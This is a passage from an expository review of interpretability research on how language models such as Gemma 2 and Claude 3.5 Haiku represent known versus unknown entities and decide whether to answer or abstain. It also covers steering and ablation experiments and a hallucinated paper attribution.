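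Some features were active almost only for known entities and others almost only for unknown ones, across all four types. One feature was active for "Michael Joordan" and the film "20 Angry Men", while another was active for the correct names. The features that best separated known from unknown entities were in the middle layers.

Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the features affect abstention by changing them in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and asking it 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model decline almost all of these questions, and could also make it decline a question about a famous basketball player. Removing the feature's direction from the model's weights made it decline far fewer of the 100 questions than usual. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

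The added vectors were about twice as long as the activation vectors, so strengthening a feature was a large disturbance. The removal experiment is more convincing because it shows that the model relies on this direction in normal operation. The features came from the base model, which suggests that chat training used an existing mechanism. That mechanism works partly through attention, since strengthening the "unknown" feature reduced the attention that later layers paid to the name, which they need to retrieve facts about it.

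Ferrando and colleagues also searched for features that predicted mistakes when the model did answer. The best one in an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat model had an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it activated on passages about undisclosed information, such as the cause of a fire still under investigation. It may therefore represent the general idea that something is unknown, whether the model or someone in the text lacks the information.

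In a 2025 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic researchers reported a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a user asks a question, "can't answer" features are active by default, but features for familiar entities and known answers suppress them. The model therefore answers a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan, but apologises instead of answering when asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name.

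When the Anthropic researchers strengthened the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport. Weakening them in the question about Jordan sometimes produced replies such as "Hypothetical". But strengthening the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model decline to answer about Jordan, and most interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. The researchers conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

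The same mechanism can cause false confidence when the model recognizes a person but can't answer the question about them. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave one that he did not write. Some "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because his name was familiar, and suppressing them enough made the model decline to answer. The researchers say it is unclear whether the mechanism reflects any deeper awareness of what the model knows.

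These interventions separate familiar entities from unfamiliar ones, but they don't test whether the activations separate ignorance from noise. The Karpathy question has several right answers, so a model that had learned all of them could still be uncertain about which to name. A feature that represented missing knowledge would be inactive in that case and active for an author whose papers the model had never learned, even if the two predictions had the same entropy.
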